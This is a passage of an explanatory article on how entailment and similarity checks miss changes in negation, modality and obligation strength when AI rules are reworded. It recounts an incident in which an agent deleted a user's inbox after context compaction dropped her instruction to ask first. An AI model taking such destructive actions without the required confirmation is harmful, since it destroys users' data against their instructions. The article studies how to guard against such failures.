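# How well entailment and similarity metrics detect changes in modality, negation and obligation strength

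## What is a paraphrase check, and what must it notice in a rule?

A paraphrase check is an automatic test of whether a reworded text still means what the original meant. It compares the two texts and returns a score or verdict, which someone uses to decide whether to accept the rewording or send it back. Most of the methods come from grading machine translations and summaries, where a small error lowers the score only slightly. Small errors matter more in rules, where changing one word can turn a prohibition into advice.

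People now write many such rules for AI systems in ordinary language. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, usually receives instructions from the company that deploys it before any user input. An agent, an LLM with access to tools such as a mailbox or a file system, receives further rules about what it may do with them. Guardrails, models that monitor conversations and flag violations, can work from written policies, and these can be long. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on 3,000 policies containing 61,699 distinct rules, about twenty per policy.

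### Where the rewording comes from

Translation is the clearest case. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) needed the same instructions in six languages for *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, and used a translation pipeline where no ready-made versions existed. The translation prompt in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which was used for test prompts rather than rules, tells the translator to "preserve modality, stance, and polarity exactly", and lists must, should, can, uncertainty and negation. Someone still has to check whether the translator complied.

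Summaries are riskier, because a summary has to leave things out. When an agent's session approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the software replaces the history with a summary, which developers call compaction. Fortune (2026) reported in February that an agent had deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Yue's explanation, which Simon Willison reproduced on a weblog, was that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such instructions side constraints, because removing one changes what conduct is acceptable but not the task. A summary that omits one can therefore look complete to anyone who only wants the work to continue. *Benchmarks Are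 Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in coding work, between what to build, how to work and what not to touch.

Models also rewrite prompts to improve them. Many rounds of rewriting can overwrite something crucial, which *RiOT* (2025) calls "semantic drift". *POaaS* (2026) describes a service that edits prompts for small models and guards against drift with the simplest kind of paraphrase check. The service accepts an edit only if one minus the lexical similarity of the two versions stays within a fixed bound. Plain-language versions raise the same problem outside AI. *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) studies simplified legal clauses and cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 decision that held the airline liable because its chatbot had misstated the airline's policy.

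For a single rule, the best check is probably a careful person comparing both versions side by side, but that gets expensive quickly. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had three annotators compare each rewritten safety policy with its original on six points, and regenerated any supposedly equivalent rewrite that failed until all three accepted it. For users without annotators, they also released an automatic test that checks whether the rewrite has a suitable length, differs from the original and still contains the words for the verdicts, so a rewrite that changed "must not" to "should not" would pass.

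### A rule and its altered versions

Consider a rule for an agent with access to a file system:

> The agent must not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion.

Here are five ways to spoil it, each with a small edit.

| Edit | Resulting wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "should not" for "must not" | The agent should not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | The prohibition becomes a recommendation |
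| "is not required to" for "must not" | The agent is not required to delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | The prohibition disappears |
| Negation dropped | The agent must delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | The prohibition becomes a duty |
| Exception dropped | The agent must not delete user files. | The prohibition becomes absolute |
| Condition added | During business hours, the agent must not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | The prohibition lapses at night |

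The second edit is the easiest to miss because the word "not" is still there. Logicians write O for "it is obligatory that". With D for deletion, the original prohibition has the form O(not D), an obligation not to delete, whereas "is not required to" has the form not-O(D), no obligation to delete. Under the second wording, an agent may delete whatever it likes. The position of the added condition also matters. If "during business hours" had modified the confirmation, the agent would have to disregard a confirmation that arrived at midnight, and the rule would be stricter than before.

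Now a faithful paraphrase:

> Without the user's confirmation, the agent is forbidden to delete user files.

The paraphrase changes almost everything on the surface, including the order of the clauses, the verb of prohibition and the word that introduces the exception, but the agent's duties are the same. It doesn't state what the user confirms, but any ordinary reader would take it to be the deletion.

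Both sentences are harder to interpret for files whose deletion the user *has* confirmed. Strictly, they only forbid deletion without confirmation, but most people would also take them to permit deletion with it. Weng and colleagues face the same issue with a very similar clause: "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." One of their equivalent rewrites opens with "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable", which states a permission that the original leaves the reader to infer. Another replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", and a lawyer might well object to both changes. So even with human judges, whether two rules mean the same thing depends on how much a rule conveys beyond its literal content.

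### The parts that can change

A rewording can alter six parts of a rule like this one: the party it binds (the agent), the strength of the obligation ("must"), its polarity ("not"), the action (deleting user files), any condition that limits when the rule applies, and any exception (here, the user's confirmation). The original has no condition, so it always applies. In logic, an exception is a condition with a negation in it, since "unless the user has confirmed" amounts to "if the user has not confirmed". It is still useful to separate the two, because people write and lose them in different ways. Zhang and colleagues build their policies on a related distinction between exception rules, which can waive a violation, and conditional rules, which add a requirement in certain circumstances.

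Other inventories group the changes slightly differently. Baral, who edits Quebec statutes, groups the edits into modality, party, polarity, quantities, scope and time. In the scheme above, a tenfold increase in an amount, or "after" in place of "before", falls under the action or the condition. These minimal edits change a sentence's meaning by changing only one or a few words.

Weng and colleagues ask their annotators about force, scope and exceptions, as well as three things that no single word expresses: who bears the burden of proof, what the default is when the facts are uncertain, and how serious a matter must be before it counts as a violation. Suppose the example were rewritten as "The agent must not delete user files if the user has objected." The party, verb, negation and action are unchanged, but the rule no longer forbids deletion when the user has said nothing. A part-by-part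 check would have to catch this as a changed condition, while a check that only looked for "must not" would miss it.

### Two kinds of "must" and "may"

The word "must" expresses a requirement in "The agent must ask first" and a conclusion from evidence in "The agent must have crashed". Linguists call the first use deontic modality, the language of what is required, permitted or forbidden, and the second epistemic modality, the language of how certain or possible something is. "The agent may delete user files" is a permission in a policy but a warning in a list of known bugs. Negation widens the difference between the two readings, because "The agent may not delete the files" can mean either that deletion is forbidden or only that it might not happen.

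Obligation strength, from "must" through "should" to "may", is deontic, but rules also contain epistemic words, most often in their conditions. An example is the first "may" in "If the user may be a minor, the agent must not discuss gambling." If the condition is changed to "If the user is a minor", the prohibition is equally strong, but a suspicion that the user is a minor no longer triggers it. A check that looked for changes of strength only in the main verb would approve the new version.

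### How the checks compute a score

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) sets out several readings of these labels. On one standard reading, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. It contradicts the hypothesis if the hypothesis is false in all of those situations. The pair is neutral if the hypothesis is true in some of them and false in others. The definition refers to every possible situation because, with the simple if-then of elementary logic, any two sentences would stand in entailment or contradiction, and no pair could be neutral.

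NLI models learn from labelled examples. For SNLI, one of the main collections, workers received the caption of a photograph and wrote one alternative caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A rule does not describe anything, so these labels apply only if it is treated as a statement that the rule is in force. How well a model trained on captions works on rules treated this way is an open question. The instructions for MNLI, a later collection, come somewhat closer to covering rules because they refer to hypotheses that are necessarily "true or appropriate".

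Given a pair of sentences, the model returns three probabilities, e for entailment, c for contradiction and n for neutral, which add up to one. Turning these into a metric requires choosing a formula and a direction. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) try five formulas (e, −c, e − n, e − c and e − n − 2c), each with the original as premise, with the candidate as premise, and with the average of the two. In forward entailment, the original entails the paraphrase, so the paraphrase adds nothing, while in backward entailment, the paraphrase entails the original, so it loses nothing. Two sentences mean the same thing only if both hold, which is called bidirectional entailment.

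The result depends heavily on how the scores for the two directions are combined. The original rule entails the business-hours version, because a rule that always holds also holds from nine to five, but the business-hours version does not entail the original. Suppose a model gives e = 0.95 forward and e = 0.10 backward (invented figures). The average, about 0.53, looks like a borderline case, while the lower score, 0.10, looks like a failure. Baral uses the lower score as the bidirectional score. This two-way test is too demanding for summaries, because no summary entails the whole of its source. After compaction, the relevant question is whether the summary entails the rule.

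Embedding similarity compares two texts as vectors, or lists of numbers, without testing for entailment. A model produces these vectors so that texts about similar things tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine is the same whichever text comes first, so it cannot show whether a paraphrase has added or lost something.

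BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares words instead of whole texts. A model assigns each word, or piece of a word, a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore matches each word in the original with the word in the paraphrase whose vector is closest by cosine, and the average similarity of these matches is the recall, R. Matching each word in the paraphrase with the closest word in the original gives the precision, P, and the usual score is 2PR/(P + R). Since even unrelated sentences score well above zero, Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average for random pairs. They also offer weights that favour rare words, but these suit a collection of rules poorly, because if every sentence contains "must", the weight of "must" falls to about zero. With or without these weights, similarity scores barely change after edits like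 those in the table.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or approve a text. The prompt contains the two versions, a question, and the form the answer should take. Baral's judge scores each pair out of ten, deducting one point for each legal error, and rates every pair five times because an LLM may answer the same question differently each time. Wang and colleagues ask only for a yes or no on whether a user's constraint is still present in the summary. A yes-or-no verdict is easy to act on, but it has no middle value for a rule that is still present in a weaker form.

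### Two kinds of error

Every check that produces a score needs a cut-off, and any cut-off can produce two kinds of error. In a false approval, the check accepts a paraphrase whose meaning has changed, and a different rule takes effect without anyone's knowledge. In a false rejection, the check rejects a faithful paraphrase, which wastes a good translation or a reviewer's time. If false rejections happen often, people will stop paying attention to the check. Neither error rate means much alone, because a check that rejected everything would never make a false approval. A false approval can also make a rule stricter. If the paraphrase dropped the exception, the agent would refuse to delete files that the user had expressly told it to delete.

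Chen and Eger test for both errors at once. They take a text, a paraphrase with the same meaning but very different wording, and a near-copy with one serious error, and require the metric to score the paraphrase above the near-copy. The file-deletion rule shows why this is difficult. Of its eleven distinct words, the "should not" version keeps ten and the faithful paraphrase keeps five. If a check only counts shared words, any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase will also accept the altered rule.

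## Which changes to a rule would a perfect entailment check let through?

Entailment does not depend on how many words two sentences share, so an NLI model could in principle tell the faithful paraphrase of the file-deletion rule from its altered versions. But even a model that never mislabelled a pair would let some altered rules through, because the original entails them. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, shows which ones.

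### From "must" to "may"

Logicians take obligation, O(A), as basic and define the other notions from it. A is forbidden if not doing A is obligatory, O(not A). A is permitted, P(A), if it is not forbidden, so P(A) is short for not-O(not A). A is not obligatory, not-O(A), if the agent is permitted not to do it, which is the same as P(not A). These four statuses form the deontic square.

| | Doing A | Not doing A |
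|---|---|---|
| **Required** | O(A), "must" | O(not A), "must not" |
| **Permitted** | P(A), "may" | P(not A), "need not" |

Statuses on the same diagonal contradict each other, and each status in the top row entails the one directly below it. These downward entailments depend on one axiom, O(A) → not-O(not A), which rules out conflicting duties. Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, calls it schema D and explains that what someone commands is usually also permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) justifies it with possible worlds. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it. A is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, and permitted if it holds in at least one. As long as an acceptable world exists, whatever holds in all of them holds in at least one, so O(A) entails P(A).

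A check that tests only forward entailment therefore accepts "The agent may ask for confirmation" as a paraphrase of "The agent must ask for confirmation", and "need not delete" as a paraphrase of "must not delete". A check that tests only backward entailment accepts the reverse changes. It allows "must" to replace "may", which makes an optional step compulsory, and "must not" to replace "need not".

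Standard deontic logic makes every tautology obligatory, so any rule entails "The agent must either delete the file or not delete it", and a forward-only check would accept this empty sentence as a paraphrase. A backward-only check would accept a rewording that imposes conflicting duties, because the axiom that "must" implies "may" makes such duties inconsistent, and an inconsistent text entails everything. Philosophers dispute both results. People do make incompatible promises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several logics that tolerate such conflicts. If a logic tolerates them by giving up the axiom, "must" no longer guarantees "may". The treatment of conflicts could matter for long policies, in which one rule may require what another forbids.

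### The example rule in both directions

The table below takes "unless" strictly and treats each rule as a statement that the rule is in force.

| Reworded rule | Forward: the original entails it | Backward: it entails the original |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | Yes | No |
| The agent is not required to delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | Yes | No |
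| The agent must delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | No | No |
| The agent must not delete user files. | No | Yes |
| During business hours, the agent must not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion. | Yes | No |
| The agent must not delete user files unless the user has confirmed the deletion during business hours. | No | Yes |
| The agent must not delete user files if the user has objected. | Yes | No |
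| Without the user's confirmation, the agent is forbidden to delete user files. | Yes | Yes |

The row about objections assumes that a user who has objected has not also confirmed. Of the seven altered versions, a forward-only check accepts four and a backward-only check accepts two. Only the bidirectional check rejects all seven and accepts the faithful paraphrase in the last row.

More specific wording can strengthen or weaken a rule, depending on where it occurs. Permanent deletion is a kind of deletion, so "must delete permanently" entails "must delete". Prohibitions reverse the direction, so "must not delete" entails "must not delete permanently". Adding "permanently" to a prohibition therefore weakens it, although the longer sentence may look more careful. If-clauses also reverse the direction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on disjunction, a fee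 reduction for Europeans entails a fee reduction for Italians.

Some differences between rules can be expressed only in a logic that has the right operators. "The agent must ensure that user files are not deleted" sounds close to "The agent must not delete user files", but it also obliges the agent to stop other people from deleting them. A logic that represents only whether files end up deleted cannot express this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes logics that add an operator for what a particular agent brings about, and in most of them the duty to ensure is strictly stronger than the duty not to delete.

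A "no" in one column does not show how serious the change is. "Should not" still advises against deletion and "is not required to" leaves no restriction, yet both get the same pair of answers, as would a version that exempted only empty files. The probabilities from an NLI model would not help, because they measure the model's confidence in each label, and a perfect model would assign the same probabilities in all three cases. Entailment does give a partial ranking. The original entails "should not", which entails "is not required to", so the last is the weakest. But "should not" and the business-hours version do not entail each other, so someone has to judge which is worse.

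### Where "should" belongs

Deontic logicians often read the obligation operator O as "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with this reading using the sentence "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend." This is sensible advice, but if "ought" means O, it becomes a contradiction, because skipping is permitted, P(not A), while attending is obligatory, O(A). "Must" expresses the duty that rules out skipping the meeting.

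Linguists call "should" and "ought" weak necessity modals, and "must" and "have to" strong ones. Silk (2012) treats it as well established that "should" is stronger than "may" and weaker than "must". Kaufmann reports a test from Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou. It is fine to say that Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to, but odd to say that she has to but it's not the case that she ought to. Staniszewski's *A variable force analysis of positive polarity neg-raising modals* discusses an example from Vincent Homer about training for a marathon. Someone who "should" train every day can skip a day and still run the race, but someone who "must" train every day cannot.

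Von Fintel and Iatridou explain the difference with two standards. "Must" covers every world that meets the main standard, here running the marathon. "Should" covers only those that also do best by a secondary standard, such as feeling good. Whatever holds in all the "must" worlds therefore holds in all the "should" worlds, so "must" entails "should". Whatever holds in all the "should" worlds holds in at least some of the "must" worlds, so "should" entails "may". Neither entailment holds in reverse. By the same reasoning, "must not" entails "should not", which entails "need not".

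Another account, in the chapter *Weak Necessity*, treats necessity as a matter of degree. Staniszewski argues that the basic meaning of "should" is closer to "may" and gets stronger in positive statements. The evidence includes questions such as "Should we be down here?", asked by two people who find themselves among dangerous supplies in a basement. They want to know whether being there is okay, not whether it is required. Rules can use "should" the same way, as in "If the agent is unsure whether it should delete a file, it must ask." Changing "should" to "is required to" would alter when the agent has to ask.

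Negation affects these verbs differently. Yanovich summarises a classification by Iatridou and Hedde Zeijlstra, in which "must" and "should" apply to the negated action, whereas negation applies to "have to" and German *müssen* themselves. "Must delete" and "has to delete" are interchangeable, but "must not delete" and "does not have to delete" are not. Translating "must not" word for word into German, with *müssen* and *nicht*, would turn a prohibition into "need not". There is no similar split between strong and weak permission. Mirrazi and Zeijlstra find in *Missing words and missing worlds* that "could" and "might" are generally no weaker than "can" and "may".

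### Duties with conditions

So far, every "if" has been the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when the if-part is true and the then-part is false. On this reading, an unconditional duty entails every conditional version of itself. For example, "The agent must not delete user files" entails "If a user file contains malware, the agent must not delete it."

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that material conditionals fit duties badly. His example has four sentences: Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; it ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them; and he does not go. The four are consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three ways of writing them in standard deontic logic. One implies that Jones both ought and ought not to tell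 the neighbours, which breaks the axiom against conflicting obligations. In each of the other two, one of the four sentences follows trivially from another.

Many logicians therefore use a dyadic (two-place) operator, O(B | A), which means that B is obligatory given A. In Bengt Hansson's early version from 1969, it is true if B holds in all of the best worlds where A holds. The ordinary monadic O(B) is the special case with no condition. This lets an unconditional duty give way in special circumstances. Suppose the agent must not delete user files, but must delete any file that contains malware. In the best worlds there is no malware and the agent deletes nothing. In the best of the worlds that contain malware, it deletes the infected file. The general prohibition is true, but "If a file contains malware, the agent must not delete it" is false. This is arguably closer to how people write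 policies, with a default rule and later clauses that override it.

Most of the entries in the table still hold. If at least one of the best worlds satisfies a condition, the best worlds with that condition are some of the best worlds overall, so the duty still applies. This covers conditions such as its being business hours or a user's not having confirmed, since neither means that anything has gone wrong. The two readings differ for conditions under which something has already gone wrong, which many safety rules are about. The bidirectional test reports a change on either reading, but anyone who labels pairs for testing a one-way check has to decide which logic the labels follow.

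A drawback of the dyadic approach is that, in Hansson's system, "If the user objects, the agent must stop" and "The user has objected" do not together entail "The agent must stop". Many defenders of the approach allow the inference only once nobody can change whether the condition holds. A summary of an agent's session might well replace the conditional rule with its current consequence, and whether the session history entails that summary then depends on the logic used.

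### Where ordinary readers disagree with the logic

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that a duty to post a letter entails a duty to post it or burn it, by the principle that if doing A entails doing B, then a duty to do A entails a duty to do B. By the same principle, "The agent must encrypt the file" entails "The agent must encrypt the file or publish it", a duty that the agent could fulfil by publishing it. The replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include Hector-Neri Castañeda's, that the inference is valid but sounds odd because nobody who knew that John ought to post the letter would say merely that he ought to post it or burn it. Frank Jackson and Lou Goble reject the principle. Castañeda's reply doesn't help a forward-only check, since a model that rewrites rules may well produce the weaker sentence. The bidirectional test catches the change, because a duty to encrypt or publish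 does not entail a duty to encrypt.

With permissions, the bidirectional test can be too strict. Readers take "The agent may archive or delete old files" to allow both options, an inference called free choice permission. This inference isn't valid in standard deontic logic, where the sentence requires only one acceptable world in which the agent does one or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Kamp showed in 1973 that adding free choice to the logic without other changes would make any permission entail every other. Permission to archive already entails permission to archive or delete, which would then entail permission to delete. A perfect check based on the standard logic would therefore reject "The agent may archive old files and may delete them" as a paraphrase, although almost any reader would accept it.

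Whether this rejection is an error depends on whether free choice is part of the literal meaning. Negated sentences suggest that it isn't. "No one is allowed to eat the cake or the ice cream" forbids both, but if free choice were part of the literal meaning, the sentence would deny only that people may choose freely between them. However, recent theories by Simon Goldstein and Maria Aloni explain the negated sentences without treating free choice as a conversational suggestion.

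"May" also tends to suggest "need not". The philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires, so someone who says "or" when "and" was available suggests "not both". Similarly, writing "may" when "must" was available suggests that there is no duty. Kaufmann observes that words of permission convey that taking the option is no better than avoiding it. A speaker can cancel the suggestion by saying "You may leave; in fact, you must", so "must" still entails "may". But a person asked whether "The agent must ask" makes "The agent may ask" definitely true could reasonably say no. A model that learned from such answers might reject the weakened rule even in a forward-only check, though only experiments can show whether this happens.

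"May not" has two deontic readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Jane Doe may not light the candle" to mean that she is permitted not to light it, P(not A). Kaufmann discusses "In the Netherlands, they may not sell cigarettes to people under 16", which is a prohibition, O(not A). Most readers of a policy would take "may not" as a prohibition, so "may not delete" is usually a faithful paraphrase of "must not delete". On the permission reading, it means the same as "need not delete", so even a perfect check has to select one reading before it can compare the two rules.

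Some changes pass even the bidirectional test. In standard deontic logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden", so "The agent has permission to delete temporary files" is equivalent to "The agent is not forbidden to delete temporary files". Kaufmann distinguishes strong permission, which someone has explicitly given, from weak permission, which only requires that the action be compatible with the rules. "Has permission" expresses the strong kind. If the agent's instructions limit it to actions that someone has explicitly allowed, it may delete temporary files under the first sentence but not under the second.

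A longer rewording of a rule can also mislead, even if it is logically equivalent to the original. "The agent must log each deletion" is equivalent to "The agent must log each deletion and notify the user, or log each deletion and not notify the user." The longer version suggests that the agent may choose whether to notify the user, which the original leaves to other rules. Some logicians now reject the principle that logically equivalent actions are always equally obligatory.

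### Can a command entail anything?

Entailment depends on truth, but rules and commands are arguably neither true nor false. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the logician David Makinson as saying that "it makes no sense to describe norms as true or as false". Yet some inferences between commands seem inescapable. If someone orders an agent to keep all logs, and a certain file is a log, the agent has to keep that file. This conflict is known as Jørgensen's dilemma.

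The most common reply distinguishes a norm from a statement about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an official can say "You may park here for one hour" to grant permission, and a passer-by can say it to report that the permission exists. The report is true or false, so it can entail other reports. Some philosophers add that the official's words are also true, because saying them creates the permission. This reply justifies treating a rule as a statement that the rule is in force, but it does not explain how a set of norms can require anything beyond what it explicitly states.

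Other replies try to avoid treating norms as true or false. Input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats conditional norms as pairs of a condition and a result, taking facts as input and producing obligations as output. But it is unclear how to combine these obligations with "not", "or" or another obligation. Gupta and colleagues treat norms as constraints, so that an obligation excludes every world where the required thing does not happen. Kit Fine describes a command by the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. His approach suggests testing a paraphrased command by checking whether the same actions comply with both versions and the same actions contravene both.

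NLI datasets do not follow any of these theories consistently. *When Truth Matters* (Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues, 2023) starts from the position that nothing follows logically from a question, a command or an incomprehensible fragment, so the correct label for any pair with such a premise is neutral. The paper reports 153 such premises in a random sample of 1,000 from MNLI. The people who wrote the hypotheses still had to produce entailments and contradictions for them. In one pair, "Happy Hanukkah, everybody!" is labelled as entailing "Everyone, have a happy Hanukkah!"

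Gubelmann and colleagues then tested three models trained on MNLI on 1,218 pairs whose premises were questions, commands or fragments. The models labelled only about 32 percent of the pairs neutral. MNLI's own labels for these pairs are split almost evenly three ways, so a model that had learned to imitate them would score about the same. Further training on pairs with such premises, all labelled neutral, raised the best model to 89 percent. The models' accuracy on MNLI's own test set fell from about 87 to 77 percent, and the researchers attribute roughly two thirds of that drop to wrong labels in MNLI. In December 2022, they also tested an early version of ChatGPT on 96 pairs that MNLI's writers had intended as entailments, and it accepted 54 percent of them.

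This correction would make a model useless for checking rules written as commands. Gubelmann and colleagues state that no inference relation holds between a command and its paraphrase, however close their meanings. A model that applied this principle perfectly would label "Do not delete user files without confirmation" neutral towards every paraphrase, so every paraphrase would fail the bidirectional test. Rules with "must" are grammatically statements, so they largely avoid the problem. For rules in the imperative, a developer could first turn both versions into reports, such as "The policy forbids the agent to delete user files without confirmation", but this rewording can itself change the strength of the rule.

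## Why do similarity scores stay high when a sentence is negated?

Embedding similarity can be applied to commands because it doesn't require a sentence to be true or false. But the vectors for "Do not delete user files" and "Delete user files" will probably point in almost the same direction.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, illustrates this with a headline from the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", is paired with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the human rating for the pair is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao also negated the headline, then used nine embedding models to compute the original's cosine similarity to the paired sentence and to the negation. Five of the models appear below.

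| Model | Headline and paraphrase | Headline and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine models placed the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase. The exception, multilingual-e5, gave a tie.

### How often the negation is closer

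Cao repeated the comparison on the benchmark's training pairs with eight "universal" embedding models, which are trained on varied data to suit many tasks, and two older sentence encoders. A rule-based program negated the first sentence of each pair by adding or removing a word such as "not". Cao sorted the pairs into five bands by human rating and counted how often the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner.

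In the lowest band (0 to 0.2), the negation was closer in 99.27 percent of cases on average. The next two bands gave similar results. In the fourth band (0.6 to 0.8), the negation was closer in 51.57 percent of cases. The top band was the only one where the partner was usually closer, in 77.25 percent of cases. Cao also gives 77.25 percent as the universal models' average accuracy on separate test sentences, so the top-band figure may come from those sentences.

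The 99 percent is less alarming than it looks, because partners in the lowest band are mostly about something else. "The horse is not white" surely has more in common with "The horse is white" than with a sentence about trains. The top band matters more for a paraphrase check, because the partner there is a close paraphrase, and the negation still scored higher almost a quarter of the time. A working check also has a harder task than Cao's models had. It has only one rewording at a time, with no other sentence to rank it against, so it has to compare the score with a fixed cut-off. That cut-off can't be the same for every model, since the E5 models gave even the least similar pairs scores between 0.6 and 1.

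### What training rewards

Developers usually train embedding models by contrast. The model receives a batch of sentences, each with a partner that should count as similar, and treats the partners of all the other sentences as dissimilar. For each sentence, training lowers the quantity

−log( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ) )

where s is the cosine between the sentence and its own partner, the sum runs over the cosines s_j with every partner in the batch, and τ is a small constant. The quantity falls when the sentence's own partner moves closer or the others move away.

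The effect depends on how partners are chosen. *SNCSE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that need no human labels. In these methods, a sentence's partner is often the same sentence encoded a second time with slight random changes inside the network, and the other sentences in the batch are random. A model can do very well at this task by detecting which texts share words and a topic, because its training data almost never include two texts that share their words but disagree. *SNCSE* calls the result feature suppression.

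They measured it on 5,000 sentences with SimCSE, a model trained this way. Cosines clustered around 0.30 for random sentence pairs and around 0.93 for a sentence and its negation. The metric's margin is the drop in score from a meaning-changing edit, as a share of the drop from an identical pair to an unrelated pair. An identical pair scores 1, so the margin for negation is (1 − 0.93)/(1 − 0.30), or about 10 percent.

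A more basic cause, according to Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, is that language models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites tend to occur in the same contexts. Modal verbs also share contexts, since both "may" and "must" fit between "the agent" and "delete".

### What human similarity ratings measure

The standard benchmarks do little to correct this. On the rating scale behind the STS Benchmark, 0 means two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share only a topic, and 0.4 that they also share some details. At 0.6 they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, at 0.8 they differ only in unimportant details, and at 1 they are completely equivalent. Most of the scale measures how much subject matter the texts share, and it has no level for contradiction. Marelli et al. (2014) had people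 judge relatedness and entailment separately for the roughly 10,000 sentence pairs in SICK, so a pair can be rated closely related and also labelled contradictory.

An experiment in *SNCSE* shows that developers who want a high score on these benchmarks have good reason to keep negations close to the original sentences. The researchers generated a negation of each training sentence and tried several ways of using it. A model that ignored the negations reached an average correlation of 78.21 (out of 100) with human similarity ratings. Pushing negations away as if they were unrelated sentences cut this to 74.37, while treating them as *equivalent* to the originals cut it only to 77.11. The best result, 78.97, came from keeping the cosine for a negation between 0.1 and 0.3 below the cosine for the true partner. Even that version put most negations at around 0.90, a margin of about 16 percent.

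### One word among many

The problem is worse in longer sentences. Many models compute a sentence's vector by averaging the vectors of its words. If n words have the average m, adding a word with vector w moves the average by (w − m)/(n + 1). Adding "not" to a nine-word sentence therefore moves the average a tenth of the way towards the vector for "not", and adding it to a 39-word sentence moves the average only a fortieth of the way. In real models, "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it, which weakens the effect of length but doesn't remove it.

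Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, tested the effect of negation on similarity scores by inserting either "not" or an article at random places in Dutch and English sentences. They then measured how far the two sets of cosine similarities overlapped, where 0 means the sets are fully separate and 1 means they are not separated at all. With the multilingual model LaBSE, the overlap on English web text was 0.36 for short sentences and 0.56 for sentences of all lengths. Two other models had overlaps above 0.94 throughout, so inserting "not" affected their scores about as much as inserting an article. Most of the models tested are several years old, and random insertion often produces ungrammatical sentences.

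*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a negated sentence scores closer to the original than a near-paraphrase does. The original is a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars, which begins by saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. "Very well" raises the likelihood a little, but that version is still much closer in meaning to the original than the negated one. The difference in scores may be entirely because the first edit adds two words and the second only one.

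### Is the information missing or outweighed?

These results may not mean that embeddings lack any record of negation. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair, because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing nearly everything. In Frias's material, a typical reversal shared about 72 percent of its distinct words with the original, while a full rewording shared about 6 percent. In this unequal comparison, reversals moved the vector less than rewordings in all 180 cases.

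Frias therefore built 80 pairs in which faithful and opposite versions each had either high or low word overlap. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the vector more than faithful versions did in 29 of 36 comparisons. At high overlap, the two best models separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version scores above a randomly chosen altered one, so 0.5 is chance. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, but the result is hard to explain if the vectors contain no information about negation.

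This doesn't make the checks in use reliable, because the best cut-off for the same pairs shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on word overlap. Frias tried five cut-offs found in existing software, from 0.30 to 0.95, with nine model configurations on two tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and on altered versions, had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.70.

Cao's repair also suggests that the information is present. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension of the vectors. For a sentence T, a paraphrase P and a negation N, Cao subtracts each dimension's term in the cosine of T and N from its term in the cosine of T and P. A positive difference means that the dimension helps to rank the paraphrase first. Averaging over many such triples, and dividing by the largest average, gives a value v_k for each dimension k, which then receives the weight

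w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σ e^(a·v_i)

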